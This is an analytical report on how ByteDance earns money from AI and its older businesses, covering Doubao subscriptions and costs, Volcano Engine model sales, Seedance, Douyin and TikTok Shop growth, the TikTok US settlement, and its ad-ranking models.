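ByteDance makes most of its money from advertising, but advertising is a poor fit for an assistant like Doubao. Someone who asks Doubao which washing machine to buy needs to know that nobody paid for the answer, whereas an advert between two Douyin videos only takes a few seconds of the user's time.

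Doubao also has less user attention to sell to advertisers. Chinese mobile users spent an average of 189.8 hours online in September, according to 观点新媒体, and the average Doubao user spent a little over two hours in the app. Those two hours could still be valuable for advertising, because people often tell an assistant exactly what they want.

Shopping inside the chat uses this more directly. The user asks for a product, the assistant finds it, and the company takes a commission on the sale. 杨 reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are all trying to take users from conversation to payment, starting with their own services. For ByteDance that means Douyin's shops. The group would gain little from a sale in Doubao that would have happened in Douyin anyway, as some might.

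There is no published figure for Doubao's income from either source. Before the paid launch, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Doubao earned less than CNY 1 million a day in total, as 龙 notes. At that rate, it would earn less than CNY 365 million (about $54 million) a year.

### Doubao Work

Doubao's largest known income comes from companies. On 25 August 2026, ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an assistant that completes office tasks. By 18 November, it had more than 8 million daily users and over CNY 2 billion (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue from companies, according to ByteDance's own figures in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026). Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of subscription income scaled up to a full year, so ByteDance will collect CNY 2 billion only if its customers stay that long.

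ByteDance built Doubao Work into Feishu, its existing software for documents, meetings and messages, which already had more than CNY 3 billion in annual recurring revenue in 2025. In *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026), 吕 credits Feishu's customers with much of Doubao Work's quick growth. ByteDance hasn't said how much of the CNY 2 billion is new spending rather than money that might have gone to Feishu anyway.

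Doubao has a huge lead among consumers, but not among office users. Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users in early November, and Tencent puts WorkBuddy's revenue at over $500 million a year. But Tencent extrapolated that figure from a single week, and 吕 points out that a month is normally the shortest reasonable period to use.

Since 12 November, Doubao Work has offered models from Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek alongside ByteDance's own. This makes it a better product, but it suggests that ByteDance's models alone were not enough to attract office users.

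This income can't have improved Zhang's 2026 ranking much. Doubao Work launched one week before Hurun's snapshot date, and the valuation Hurun used was at least two months old by then.

### What free users cost

LatePost put Doubao's computing bill at tens of millions of yuan a day, against income of less than CNY 1 million. Xsignal, quoted in 第一财经资讯's *豆包将推付费版，第三方称上月月活首次下滑* (2026), estimates that running the models costs about CNY 8 billion a year. That is about CNY 22 million a day, which is consistent with LatePost's figure. Xsignal counts the chips separately, at tens of billions of yuan a year.

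Analysts at Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated a much higher cost of CNY 132 million to CNY 240 million a day. They seem to have included all the traffic through ByteDance's Doubao models, which Volcano Engine reported as 120 trillion tokens a day for March. At CNY 1.1 to CNY 2 per million tokens, that volume would cost exactly what they estimated. The traffic includes use by companies that pay for access to the models, so the estimate is probably much too high for the free app.

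The table divides each cost estimate by the 345 million people who used Doubao in March 2026. The last column shows how many subscribers paying CNY 68 a month would be needed to cover that cost, assuming they cost nothing extra to serve.

| Estimate | Cost a year (CNY billion) | Cost per user a year (CNY) | Subscribers needed (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xsignal, without chips | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Guolian Minsheng, low | 48 | 140 | 59 |
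| Guolian Minsheng, high | 88 | 254 | 107 |

By the lowest estimate, Doubao costs ByteDance about CNY 2 per user per month, and the company is profitable enough to afford that easily for years. Ten million subscribers would be 3% of Doubao's March users, the highest share that Morgan Stanley considered. Covering the cost of the chips as well would take several times as many subscribers.

### Why the Doubao brand is worth only CNY 8.5 billion

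Hurun valued the Doubao brand at CNY 8.5 billion in August 2026, the highest of the eight AI brands in its ranking. It valued the Douyin brand at CNY 300 billion, according to the Shanghai government. That is 35 times as much, though Douyin has only about two and a half times as many users as Doubao.

Those figures value only the brand names. One common way to value a name is to estimate what another company would pay each year to use it, which depends heavily on how much that company could sell under the name. A mostly free product therefore gets a low brand value, however many people use it, and the business behind it could be worth many times as much. The comparison with Douyin still shows how far Doubao is from making money from its users.

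### Are users worth having before they pay?

ByteDance has reason to seek users before profit. Toutiao, Douyin and TikTok all built their audiences before they made much money, and an assistant that people consult every day could become the place where they search, shop and book. If Doubao eventually made CNY 50 a year in profit from each of its 419 million users, it would earn about CNY 21 billion a year. At the ten to twelve times profit at which Hurun valued ByteDance, Doubao would be worth CNY 210 billion to CNY 250 billion. An investor who believed this could reasonably have paid more for ByteDance shares in 2026, when Doubao was still losing money.

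The CNY 50 figure is invented, however, and Doubao's costs differ from Douyin's. Another viewer costs Douyin almost nothing, but 黄 argues that an AI assistant's most active users are also its most expensive. Cheaper models help only if the cost per use falls faster than use rises.

User numbers are also a poor guide to income. According to the ranking service AI产品榜, in May 2026 ChatGPT had 988 million monthly users and OpenAI earned about $24 billion a year, or roughly $24 per user. Anthropic, which sells much more to companies, earned about $47 billion a year with only 36 million people using Claude, or roughly $1,300 per user. Before it introduced subscriptions, Doubao earned less than 16 cents per user.

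The evidence on whether charging would drive users away is mixed. After news of the charges spread in May, AI产品榜 recorded Doubao's first monthly fall since it became a mass product, of about 6 million users, or 1.8%. QuestMobile then counted a record number of users in June, as 路 (2026) reports in *豆包收费背后*, and another record in September. These records are encouraging for ByteDance, but they are weak evidence of loyalty because anyone who disliked the prices could keep using the free version.

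Switching to another assistant looks easy. Doubao, Qianwen and DeepSeek had a combined 700 million monthly users in September, but only 546 million people used any such app, so tens of millions must have used at least two. If Doubao started charging for ordinary questions or filled its answers with adverts, many of its users would already have another assistant on their phones. ByteDance can probably keep its audience as long as Doubao stays free and good. That audience is worth something to investors, but much less than one that would pay to keep using Doubao.

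## What does ByteDance earn from selling AI models, cloud services and video generation?

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, earned about CNY 4.8 billion ($710 million) in the first half of 2026 from selling access to AI models in China. That was more than three times its income from model services in all of 2025, and most of it probably came from video. It was only 0.6% of ByteDance's revenue. Even the highest reported figure, an annual rate of $4 billion in July, is less than 2% of revenue.

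### What customers pay for

A company that doesn't want to train its own AI model can send text, images or video to one running in Volcano Engine's data centres and get an answer back. Volcano Engine charges for each input and output token. The industry calls this "model as a service", or MaaS. Customers can also rent servers, storage and software for building agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

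ByteDance's main language model, Doubao-Seed-2.1 Pro, has a list price of CNY 6 per million input tokens and CNY 30 per million output tokens, according to itnews' *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Denies IPO Plans, Unveils Doubao 2.1*. Suppose an online shop uses it to answer 100,000 customer emails a month. Each email, including the shop's instructions to the model, is 2,000 tokens long, and each reply is 500. The shop pays CNY 1,200 for 200 million input tokens and CNY 1,500 for 50 million output tokens, or CNY 2,700 (about $400) a month.

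It could pay less, because the instructions are the same every time. Volcano Engine can store the model's work on them for reuse, and charges only CNY 1.2 per million tokens for stored input. If the instructions make up 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens, the monthly bill falls to about CNY 1,980.

Storing earlier work also saves Volcano Engine money. Cheng's *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market* describes a second way to save, which is to read questions and write answers on different hardware suited to each task. Both techniques need complicated systems that only pay off at high volume, so a large seller can charge low prices at which a small one would lose money.

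### Revenue and targets

Volcano Engine had revenue of more than CNY 12 billion in 2024 and aimed for more than CNY 25 billion in 2025, according to the TMTPost reporter Zhang (2025). ByteDance doesn't publish accounts for the business, so it is unclear whether Volcano Engine reached that target.

Model services were a small part of the total. Cheng's *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth* reports that they brought in about CNY 1.5 billion in 2025, which is 6% of the CNY 25 billion target. Some of the rest also depends on AI, since customers can rent servers to run their own models. Ramesh reports that ByteDance has hired more sales staff and cut prices, and that the research firm IDC estimates it now has nearly 13% of China's revenue from AI cloud services.

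The reported 2026 revenue targets cover only model services. At the end of 2025 the target was CNY 10 billion, and by April Volcano Engine had raised it to CNY 15 billion, ten times the previous year's revenue. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) describes the CNY 10 billion as a target for all of Volcano Engine, but the business had already passed that figure in 2024. The model-services target had risen again by the end of October, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*, a contributed column on IDC's latest figures.

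IDC put Volcano Engine's share of China's model-service revenue in the first half of 2026 at 45.1%. The whole market was worth CNY 10.63 billion, nearly ten times as much as a year earlier, so Volcano Engine's share came to about CNY 4.8 billion. 钛媒体 points out that to reach even CNY 15 billion for the year, Volcano Engine would have to earn more than twice as much in the second half as in the first. The gap may be smaller, because IDC counts only the Chinese market and Volcano Engine also sells abroad.

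If Volcano Engine met its 2025 target and its other sales then stayed flat, CNY 15 billion from model services would make up nearly 40% of its 2026 revenue, a big change for the cloud business but a small one for ByteDance as a whole.

A separate stock market listing of Volcano Engine would give a large part of ByteDance's AI business its own market price. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said in June 2026 that he knew of no plans for a listing, according to itnews.

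### Why token counts say little about revenue

Volcano Engine's favourite statistic used to be the number of tokens its models process each day.

| Date | Tokens a day (trillion) |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0.12 |
| May 2025 | 16.4 |
| Late September 2025 | More than 30 |
| March 2026 | More than 100 |
| June 2026 | 180 |

The first two figures come from Zhang, who reports a 137-fold increase over that year, and the third comes from Caixin Global (2025). The March figure comes from CnTechPost, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, and the June figure comes from Cheng's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race*. The number of tokens has grown 1,500-fold in two years, while revenue has grown far more slowly.

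One reason is that Volcano Engine charged 99.3% less than the usual industry price when it began selling its Doubao language model in May 2024. At that discount, a seller needs 143 times the volume to earn the same revenue, so a 137-fold increase in paid use would have brought in slightly less than the original volume at the usual price.

The other reason is that most of the tokens seem to come from ByteDance's own products. IDC counts mainly what companies use on public clouds, and leaves out Doubao, Douyin, Feishu and ByteDance's other products. In the first half of 2025, it counted 536.7 trillion tokens for all sellers in China, 49% of them from Volcano Engine, according to Yicai Global (2025). Volcano Engine's share comes to about 1.5 trillion a day, while its own count for May was 16.4 trillion a day. On these figures, outside customers in China accounted for roughly a tenth of the traffic.

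The proportion was probably still low in 2026. IDC counted 2,857.9 trillion tokens across the whole market in the first half, or about 16 trillion a day, according to 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026). Even if Volcano Engine had sold all of them, that would be less than a sixth of the 100 trillion a day that LatePost reported in March. Foreign customers add some paid use that IDC doesn't count, but they would have to be very heavy users to raise the proportion much.

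ByteDance's own use of its models doesn't bring in money from customers, but it spreads engineering costs over more traffic and gives Seed feedback from real users.

Token counts have also become a worse guide to the market as a whole. DoNews' *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？* (2026) reports that IDC expected China's model-service market to use about 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026. The market used only 7% of that in the first half. IDC may have changed what it counts, but a revenue forecast based on expected tokens would have been badly wrong. Revenue grew faster than use, and the average price of a million tokens rose from about CNY 2.0 to CNY 3.7 in a year. 钛媒体 attributes much of the increase to video, which costs more than ten times as much per token as everything else. By its estimate, video made up 3 to 4% of the tokens and a third of the revenue.

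Tan now says that revenue from tokens matters most.

### Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud

On 29 October 2026, Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud each announced that IDC had ranked it first in China. Both were right, because Volcano Engine counted revenue from all kinds of models, while Alibaba counted only revenue from language models.

| IDC measure | Volcano Engine | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
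| Tokens, first half of 2025 | 49% | 27% |
| Tokens, all of 2025 | 49.5% | 28% |
| Revenue from all models, first half of 2026 | 45.1% | About 25% |
| Revenue from language models, first half of 2026 | 10.2% | 46.6% |

The 25% is 钛媒体's estimate. The last row comes from 东方财富网's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%* (2026), which puts Volcano Engine third, just behind Zhipu at 10.6%.

Language models made up 47% of the market, so Volcano Engine's share of that segment earned it only about CNY 510 million ($76 million) in six months. The other CNY 4.3 billion, 89% of its model revenue in China, came from video, images, speech and similar services. ByteDance therefore leads the market because of these other models, which Alibaba hardly sells.

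Alibaba earns far more from renting out computing power for AI than from model services. Its AI-related products brought in CNY 21.35 billion in the first half of 2026, about eight times its estimated revenue from model services. ByteDance publishes no comparable figure, so the IDC ranking can't show which company has the larger AI business overall.

### The Seed models

ByteDance released Doubao-Seed-2.1 Pro, which handles text and images, on 23 June 2026. The company designed it to write software and to work through long tasks using other programs. A version called Turbo costs about half as much. ByteDance has stopped making a separate coding model. It now also offers Seed Evolving, a model built on Seed 2.1 that it updates every week or two. Companies that want a model to behave the same way from month to month can stay with the fixed version.

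According to Volcano Engine, Seed 2.1 Pro roughly matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks. Tan told 36Kr that it could also surpass the older Claude Opus 4.6 in coding. Both comparisons come from the seller and cover only programming. Tan also said that ByteDance started later than Anthropic and OpenAI and that its overall progress was still behind theirs.

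He also proposed a better test of whether a model has caught up, which is whether customers will pay for it. Before Seed 2.1 came out, 36Kr judged that ByteDance's coding models weren't strong enough to bring in much extra revenue, and more than one of its sources thought Zhipu might be the biggest winner in coding. IDC's first-half figures are consistent with these views, but they include only a week of Seed 2.1 sales. It still seems unclear whether Seed 2.1 has caught up, since Doubao Work now offers rivals' models too.

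Tan expects language models to become the larger business eventually. For now, he says, Seedance sells more.

### What Seedance does and who buys it

Seedance turns written instructions, pictures or existing footage into video. ByteDance released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026, and it soon led the Video Arena run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. People there compare two clips made from the same instructions and choose the better one, without knowing which model made each. Seedance 2.0 scored 1,269, ahead of Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. This is good independent evidence of its quality in early 2026, although a rival's next release could end its lead.

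ByteDance has kept updating its Seedance video model. Version 2.5, which was due for release in July, can produce clips of up to 30 seconds in one go, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance Volcano Engine Unveils Upgraded Seedance 2.5 AI Video Model*.

Volcano Engine charges CNY 46 per million tokens for a new Seedance 2.0 video and CNY 28 per million when the customer supplies footage to edit. A new 15-second clip at ordinary high definition uses about 309,000 tokens and costs CNY 14, or roughly $2. Tan says that one second of an advert might once have cost CNY 100 to film, or CNY 1,500 for 15 seconds. Some generated clips are unusable, which reduces the saving, but a customer who needs ten attempts still pays CNY 140, less than a tenth of Tan's figure for filming.

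The main customers are makers of short dramas, which are cheap serials watched on phones. 王 reports in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔* that a traditional production can cost several hundred thousand to more than a million yuan. Producers use Seedance for empty scenes, complicated transitions and more distant shots that don't need lip-syncing. A few hours of adjusting prompts can replace several days of filming. About 95% of the short-drama industry reportedly uses Seedance.

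ByteDance also owns the short-drama app Hongguo, so some producers probably pay for Seedance partly with money they earn from ByteDance. If Hongguo paid them less, ByteDance would lose some of its income from Seedance.

Seedance also has customers in advertising, film and manufacturing. Weekday use is now more than twice weekend use, which Tan takes as a sign that people use it for work. By early June, it was earning Volcano Engine more than CNY 1 billion ($150 million) a month, several people at large technology companies told 36Kr. At that rate it would earn at least CNY 12 billion a year, eight times what all of Volcano Engine's model services earned in 2025.

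Demand was strong at first. Over the Lunar New Year, some users waited up to ten hours for a clip just over ten seconds long. Volcano Engine then gave priority to companies with annual contracts. This secured regular income but left other users with a tool they couldn't rely on.

### Copyright and sales abroad

Copyright concerns delayed sales of Seedance to businesses. Customers could not connect their software to it through Volcano Engine until April, at least two months after it became popular, and Tan said the company had spent that time mainly on copyright protection. A video model can reproduce recognisable characters or scenes from other people's films, and the owners may then bring claims against both the seller and any customer who publishes the result. This risk matters more to film studios and advertising agencies than to people making clips for friends.

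Reports differ on how much Seedance earns abroad. On 4 June, 王 wrote that the overseas version of this connection was not yet fully open and that most of the income came from China and some other Asian markets. Later that month, Tan said almost half of Seedance's business came from overseas. His figure may include Asian customers and Chinese companies that make videos for foreign audiences. If he was right, IDC's figures for China leave out a lot of Seedance's revenue.

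Seedance ranked second in the world by market share in early June, behind Google's Veo. When 36Kr later told Tan it had heard that Seedance was now first, he said he wasn't sure.

Seedance's closest Chinese rival is Kling, owned by the video company Kuaishou. Kling's revenue was more than CNY 850 million in the second quarter of 2026. In July it raised nearly $3 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, or about 36 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. At the same multiple, Seedance would be worth about $64 billion, or 13% of Hurun's valuation of ByteDance. The comparison is very rough, and investors may have paid for growth that Seedance, already much larger, can't match. But it shows how a business with little revenue could make up a noticeable part of ByteDance's value.

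### AI sales as a share of ByteDance's revenue

The highest figure for ByteDance's AI revenue is about $4 billion a year. *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this figure to the South China Morning Post. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) explains that this is an annualised rate for the large-model business, so ByteDance had not yet earned that much in any one year.

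A rate of $4 billion a year is about CNY 2.2 billion a month. Volcano Engine's model services in China averaged CNY 0.8 billion a month over the first half. Fast growth and foreign sales could explain most of the difference, and the $4 billion may also include subscriptions to Doubao or AI features in Feishu. ByteDance has since made these revenues harder to separate by merging Feishu's product team into Doubao's and moving Feishu's sales staff to Volcano Engine.

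Stanciuc calls the $4 billion the largest figure any Chinese company has publicly claimed, but that depends on what counts as AI revenue. Alibaba's AI-related products earned CNY 12.4 billion in the June quarter, an annual rate of more than $7 billion, though much of that came from computing power.

The table compares the estimates with ByteDance's revenue. For 2026 as a whole, it simply doubles the group's $120 billion from the first half.

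| Measure | AI revenue ($ billion) | Group revenue ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model services, 2025 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.1% |
| Model services in China, first half of 2026 | 0.7 | 120 | 0.6% |
| Model services, 2026, at the CNY 15 billion target | 2.2 | 240 | 0.9% |
| Large-model business, July 2026 rate | 4.0 | 240 | 1.7% |

Smaller business lines hardly change this. Volcano Engine had 45% of a CNY 710 million market for AI in cars in the first half, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026), and that share is worth less than $50 million. Counting all of Volcano Engine's cloud sales as AI makes more difference. If its sales outside model services stayed at the level implied by its 2025 target, adding them to CNY 15 billion from model services would give a total of $5.7 billion, or 2.4% of group revenue.

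Model services also contribute little to profit. Volcano Engine's gross margin on them, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing them, was reportedly above 55% in the first half. At that margin, its Chinese sales produced a gross profit of about $390 million before Seed's research costs, while ByteDance as a whole made a net profit of $20 billion.

Most of this income is also recent. When Capital Today bought shares at a $480 billion valuation in November 2025, Seedance 2.0 was three months from release and model services brought in about 0.1% of ByteDance's revenue. If AI was the reason for that price, Capital Today was paying for future sales.

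## How much did advertising, online shopping and the TikTok settlement add?

ByteDance's revenue grew by about 30% in the first half of 2026, mostly from advertising and shopping. In January the company settled a dispute with the American government in which it could have lost TikTok's US business. Either the revenue growth or the settlement could have raised ByteDance's valuation without Doubao. The AI that picks videos and adverts for each user is harder to classify, because it is part of the older businesses and measurably increases their sales.

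### Where the revenue growth came from

ByteDance publishes no group accounts, so figures for the whole company come from unnamed sources. The most widely used figures come from The Information. 信報財經新聞, citing them, reports that revenue rose 29% in 2025 and about 30% in the first half of 2026. The overseas share of revenue, mainly from TikTok, rose from 25% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and then rose further. The table converts those shares into dollars.

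| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Overseas ($ billion) | China ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 155 | 39 | 116 |
| 2025 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| First half of 2026 | 120 | More than 36 | Less than 84 |

Overseas revenue therefore grew by about 55% in 2025, and Chinese revenue by 20%. Overseas business accounted for a quarter of revenue in 2024 but nearly half of revenue growth in 2025. KrASIA's *ByteDance’s global e-commerce push lifts revenue as AI costs mount*, which relies on 36Kr's unnamed sources, gives similar rates of nearly 50% and roughly 20%.

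TikTok's British company, which runs the app in the UK, Europe and Latin America, had revenue of $9.1 billion in 2025, up 45.7%, and made its first profit. 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026) takes these figures from a Forbes report on the company's filing. The company's revenue is only about 15% of ByteDance's overseas total, but its growth rate is close to the one the unnamed sources gave for all overseas revenue. The same article puts ByteDance's total 2025 revenue at $186 billion, which would mean growth of 20% instead of 29%, so the group figures are less certain than their wide use suggests.

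For 2026, the split of growth between China and overseas depends on how far the overseas share of revenue rose above 30%. If it was 30% in the first half of 2025 and 32% a year later, overseas revenue grew by 39% and Chinese revenue by 26%. If it reached 35%, the rates were 52% and 21%. In *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司*, the business blogger Mr.25 (2026) estimates growth of less than 20% in China and perhaps more than 40% overseas. Those rates fit total growth of 30% only if overseas growth was well above 40%, or if the rising renminbi added a few points to Chinese revenue growth in dollars.

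Either way, ByteDance grew much faster than its Chinese rivals. Mr.25 puts first-half growth at Tencent, Alibaba, the shopping company Pinduoduo and the delivery company Meituan at around 10%. The faster growth gives investors a reason to value ByteDance and Tencent differently, even if they think the two are equally good at AI.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is closer to ByteDance in size and growth. Its revenue rose 30.4% to $117.1 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mr.25. Yet its market value in September was about $1.7 trillion, roughly three and a half times Hurun's valuation of ByteDance. Investors could have paid much more for ByteDance as an advertising company, especially once one of its political problems was resolved.

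### How a sale on Douyin becomes revenue

ByteDance can earn both advertising revenue and commission from the same sale. As an invented example, a shop spends CNY 15 on Douyin adverts to sell a CNY 100 lipstick there, then pays CNY 5 in commission. ByteDance's revenue is CNY 20, but the full CNY 100 counts towards gross merchandise value (GMV), the usual measure of a shopping platform's size. GMV is therefore far larger than revenue. Douyin's GMV was reportedly CNY 4.4 trillion in 2025, or more than $600 billion.

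ByteDance has brought its advertising and online shopping income closer together. In April 2025 it moved Qianchuan, the system that sells adverts aimed at immediate purchases, into Douyin's shopping division. Until then the advertising team had tried to maximise merchants' spending and the shopping team to maximise sales. These goals could conflict when a heavily advertised product disappointed its buyers. A month later, Qianchuan switched merchants to a service that optimises for a target return across paid and unpaid traffic combined. *抖音电商上半年GMV增速近20%，继续放缓但优于大盘*, a 36Kr article republished by 华尔街见闻, is the source for these details.

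The make-up brand Into You complains in *抖音美妆仍在增长，但品牌开始重新算账* (Sun, 2026) that its return on advertising has fallen, and that commissions, free samples, fees to live-stream hosts and returned goods reduce its profit. Higher advertising costs raise ByteDance's revenue for a while, but merchants eventually advertise less or leave.

### Douyin's shopping business is slowing

Douyin's GMV grew by 220% in 2022, 80% in 2023, 46% in 2024, nearly 30% in 2025 and just under 20% in the first half of 2026, according to the 36Kr article. During the "618" shopping festival in June, it grew by about 19%, below the 24 to 25% managers had expected. Douyin called the information inaccurate.

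The older growth rates are uncertain because 36Kr has published conflicting figures. KrASIA's *Douyin reshapes strategy to cut merchant costs as GMV grows* translates an earlier 36Kr report that put 2024 growth at about 30%, not 46%, with GMV of CNY 3.5 trillion. Mr.25's estimate for early 2026 is also lower, at about 15%. But growth does seem to be slowing. Sun cites third-party data showing that Douyin's beauty sales rose 14.5% to CNY 150.3 billion in the first half, after growing 24.1% a year earlier.

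GMV could grow more slowly in 2026 and still rise by a large amount, because the base is larger. It rose by about CNY 900 billion in 2025, from CNY 3.5 trillion to CNY 4.4 trillion. Growth of 20% in 2026 would add another CNY 880 billion, while 15% would add CNY 660 billion. Some of the growth also cost ByteDance money, since Douyin offered larger discount coupons during the festival.

Other parts of the Chinese business were growing too. Douyin passed a billion monthly users in March 2026, up 14% in a year, according to QuestMobile figures in the 36Kr article. Mr.25 estimates that Douyin's sales of local services, such as restaurant vouchers, rose by 50% in 2025 and about 30% in early 2026, and infers that Chinese advertising revenue grew by 10 to 20% in 2025. These businesses can explain steady growth in China, but they don't explain well why investors suddenly became more enthusiastic,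 because by most accounts growth in these businesses was slowing.

### TikTok Shop

Growth at TikTok Shop, the shopping service inside TikTok, was speeding up. *TikTok Shop进入"专业者红利"时代 全链路操盘能力成核心门槛* (倪, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firms Momentum Works and Tabcut that its gross merchandise value rose 92% to $50.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Southeast Asia accounted for $34.7 billion of that, up from $19.2 billion, according to *TikTok Shop's $34.7bn Southeast Asia Sales Highlight Limits Of Payments Revenue* (Wong, 2026). Sales elsewhere more than doubled, and the United States, at $11.8 billion, overtook Indonesia as the largest market.

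Momentum Works expects TikTok Shop sales of $123.5 billion for the whole of 2026, as 김 (2026) reports in *[테크 차이나] 틱톡숍 연매출 1000억달러 돌파 전망…성장 동력은 숏폼 동영상과 온라인 스토어*. This forecast isn't comparable with the nearly $100 billion for 2025 that Xiao gives in *TikTok Shop GMV nears $100 billion in 2025, sources say*, because the two estimates must be counting different things. Comparing them would suggest growth of only 24%. Momentum Works' own figures imply about $26 billion for the first half of 2025, so reaching $100 billion would have required $74 billion in the second half, yet Xiao's unnamed sources put the final quarter at just over $25 billion.

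Shopping seems unlikely to have been the main driver of overseas growth in the first half of 2026, though 36Kr's sources said it was in 2025. TikTok Shop's GMV rose by about $24 billion in the half, by Momentum Works' numbers. Assuming TikTok kept 15% of that in commissions and adverts, it gained $3.6 billion. Overseas revenue rose by about $11 billion to $14 billion, so most of the increase would have to come from elsewhere, presumably ordinary advertising. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) credits both international advertising and shopping with lifting revenue.

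### What ByteDance kept in the TikTok settlement

The American government had tried for years to separate TikTok from its Chinese owner. In 2023 ByteDance offered to store American users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials inspect its code. Politicians were not satisfied, and Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the app's US business (Fortune, 2026).

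President Trump signed an order approving a sale on 25 September 2025. TikTok signed the agreement in December, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and the new joint venture began work on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX own 15% each. ByteDance has 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%. The rest belongs to other investors, including affiliates of General Atlantic and Susquehanna, which also own shares in ByteDance.

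The joint venture protects American users' data, moderates content and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. But other TikTok companies in the US still run e-commerce, advertising and marketing, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* reports that ByteDance owns those companies outright. Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance* argues that ByteDance kept the parts of TikTok's US business that make money.

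### Did the settlement raise the share price?

The timing is consistent with the settlement having contributed to the gain, since the order, the signing and the launch of the joint venture all fell between Hurun's snapshot dates for the 2025 and 2026 lists. Investors who still feared a ban on the first date had much less reason to fear one on the second.

Reuters linked the settlement to the higher share prices that followed. *ByteDance valued at $550B in reported share sale by General Atlantic* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah, says the settlement resolved uncertainty that had "plagued" both companies. General Atlantic's asking price in the planned sale was 15% above what Capital Today had paid in November. Reuters' sources did not say how much of that increase came from the settlement, or from the easier path to a listing that Ramaswamy and Yang expected it to bring.

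The settlement alone can't explain the whole rise. Capital Today had paid a price that valued ByteDance at $480 billion before TikTok signed the agreement. It may have expected the deal to go through, since Trump had signed his order two months earlier. But HSG's fund valued the company at only about $370 billion around the time the deal closed, so buyers disagreed about much more than the ban.

Suppose TikTok's American business made up 10% of ByteDance's value and investors saw an even chance of losing it without compensation. They would have paid 5% less for the shares, so removing the threat would have raised the price by about 5%. If the American business were twice as large, the effect would roughly double. Bloomberg added a fifth to its estimate of Zhang's fortune when it cut its risk discount after the settlement. That much larger increase makes sense only if the dispute also made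 investors worry about sanctions, other countries or whether they could ever sell their shares. Some of that risk remains, and 凤凰网 reports that TikTok also faces a potentially costly fight with the European Union.

ByteDance may also gain from being able to invest in the US again. 凤凰网科技 reports that TikTok is expanding its American shopping business and trying to attract established brands. Part of the settlement's value will therefore appear later as ordinary revenue growth.

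### The AI that chooses videos and adverts

ByteDance was using AI to make money long before Doubao. Toutiao, which it launched in 2012, used software to choose articles for each reader, and Douyin and TikTok later did the same with video. Mr.25 says that ByteDance's real business is using algorithms to direct people's attention, and that short video is just one way of doing it.

A ranking model predicts how likely each user is to finish a video, click on an advert or buy something. Suppose one advertiser will pay CNY 50 for a sale and the model gives a user a 1% chance of buying. Showing that advert is worth CNY 0.50 on average. Another advertiser will pay only CNY 20, but the model gives the same user a 4% chance of buying, so that advert is worth CNY 0.80 and should go first. Better predictions produce more sales from the same number of adverts, so advertisers can afford to pay more.

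ByteDance's engineers test a new model by giving it to a random sample of users and comparing them with users who still have the old one. *RankMixer* (2025) describes a ranking model with 1.1 billion parameters, 70 times as many as its predecessor, that runs just as fast. Users who got the new model spent 1.1% more time in Douyin, and the gain was larger among those who had rarely used the app. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026) describes an even larger version of the advertising model, with 7 billion parameters.

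Two newer systems use more ideas from language models. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) describes a model that finds suitable adverts by generating short codes for them, much as a chatbot generates words. In *SepLRM*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used one large model to process up to 10,000 of a user's past actions, then shared the result with many smaller models so they didn't each have to repeat the work. The table gives the main commercial results. "Advertiser value" and "advertiser score" are ByteDance's internal measures of how well adverts perform, not its revenue.

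| System | Published | Advertising | Shopping sales per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RankMixer* | July 2025 | Value +3.9% | Not reported |
| *TokenMixer-Large* | February 2026 | Score +2.0% | +3.0% in live streams |
| *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* | September 2026 | Value +0.7% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | November 2026 | Value +2.1% | +4.8% in short videos, +0.4% in live streams |

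If advertising brought ByteDance $100 billion a year, a guess equal to about half of its 2025 revenue, a 2% gain would add $2 billion. That is nearly as much as the $2.2 billion Volcano Engine hoped to earn from model services in 2026, and it would probably be more profitable because ByteDance already has the adverts and the audience.

Tencent and Kuaishou report similar effects. *RankUp* (2026) finds that a better ranking model raised sales from adverts at Tencent by 2.2 to 4.8%, and puts the benefit at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In a week-long test at Kuaishou in September 2026, advertisers in one part of its local-services business spent 5.2% more, according to *OneLatent* (2026).

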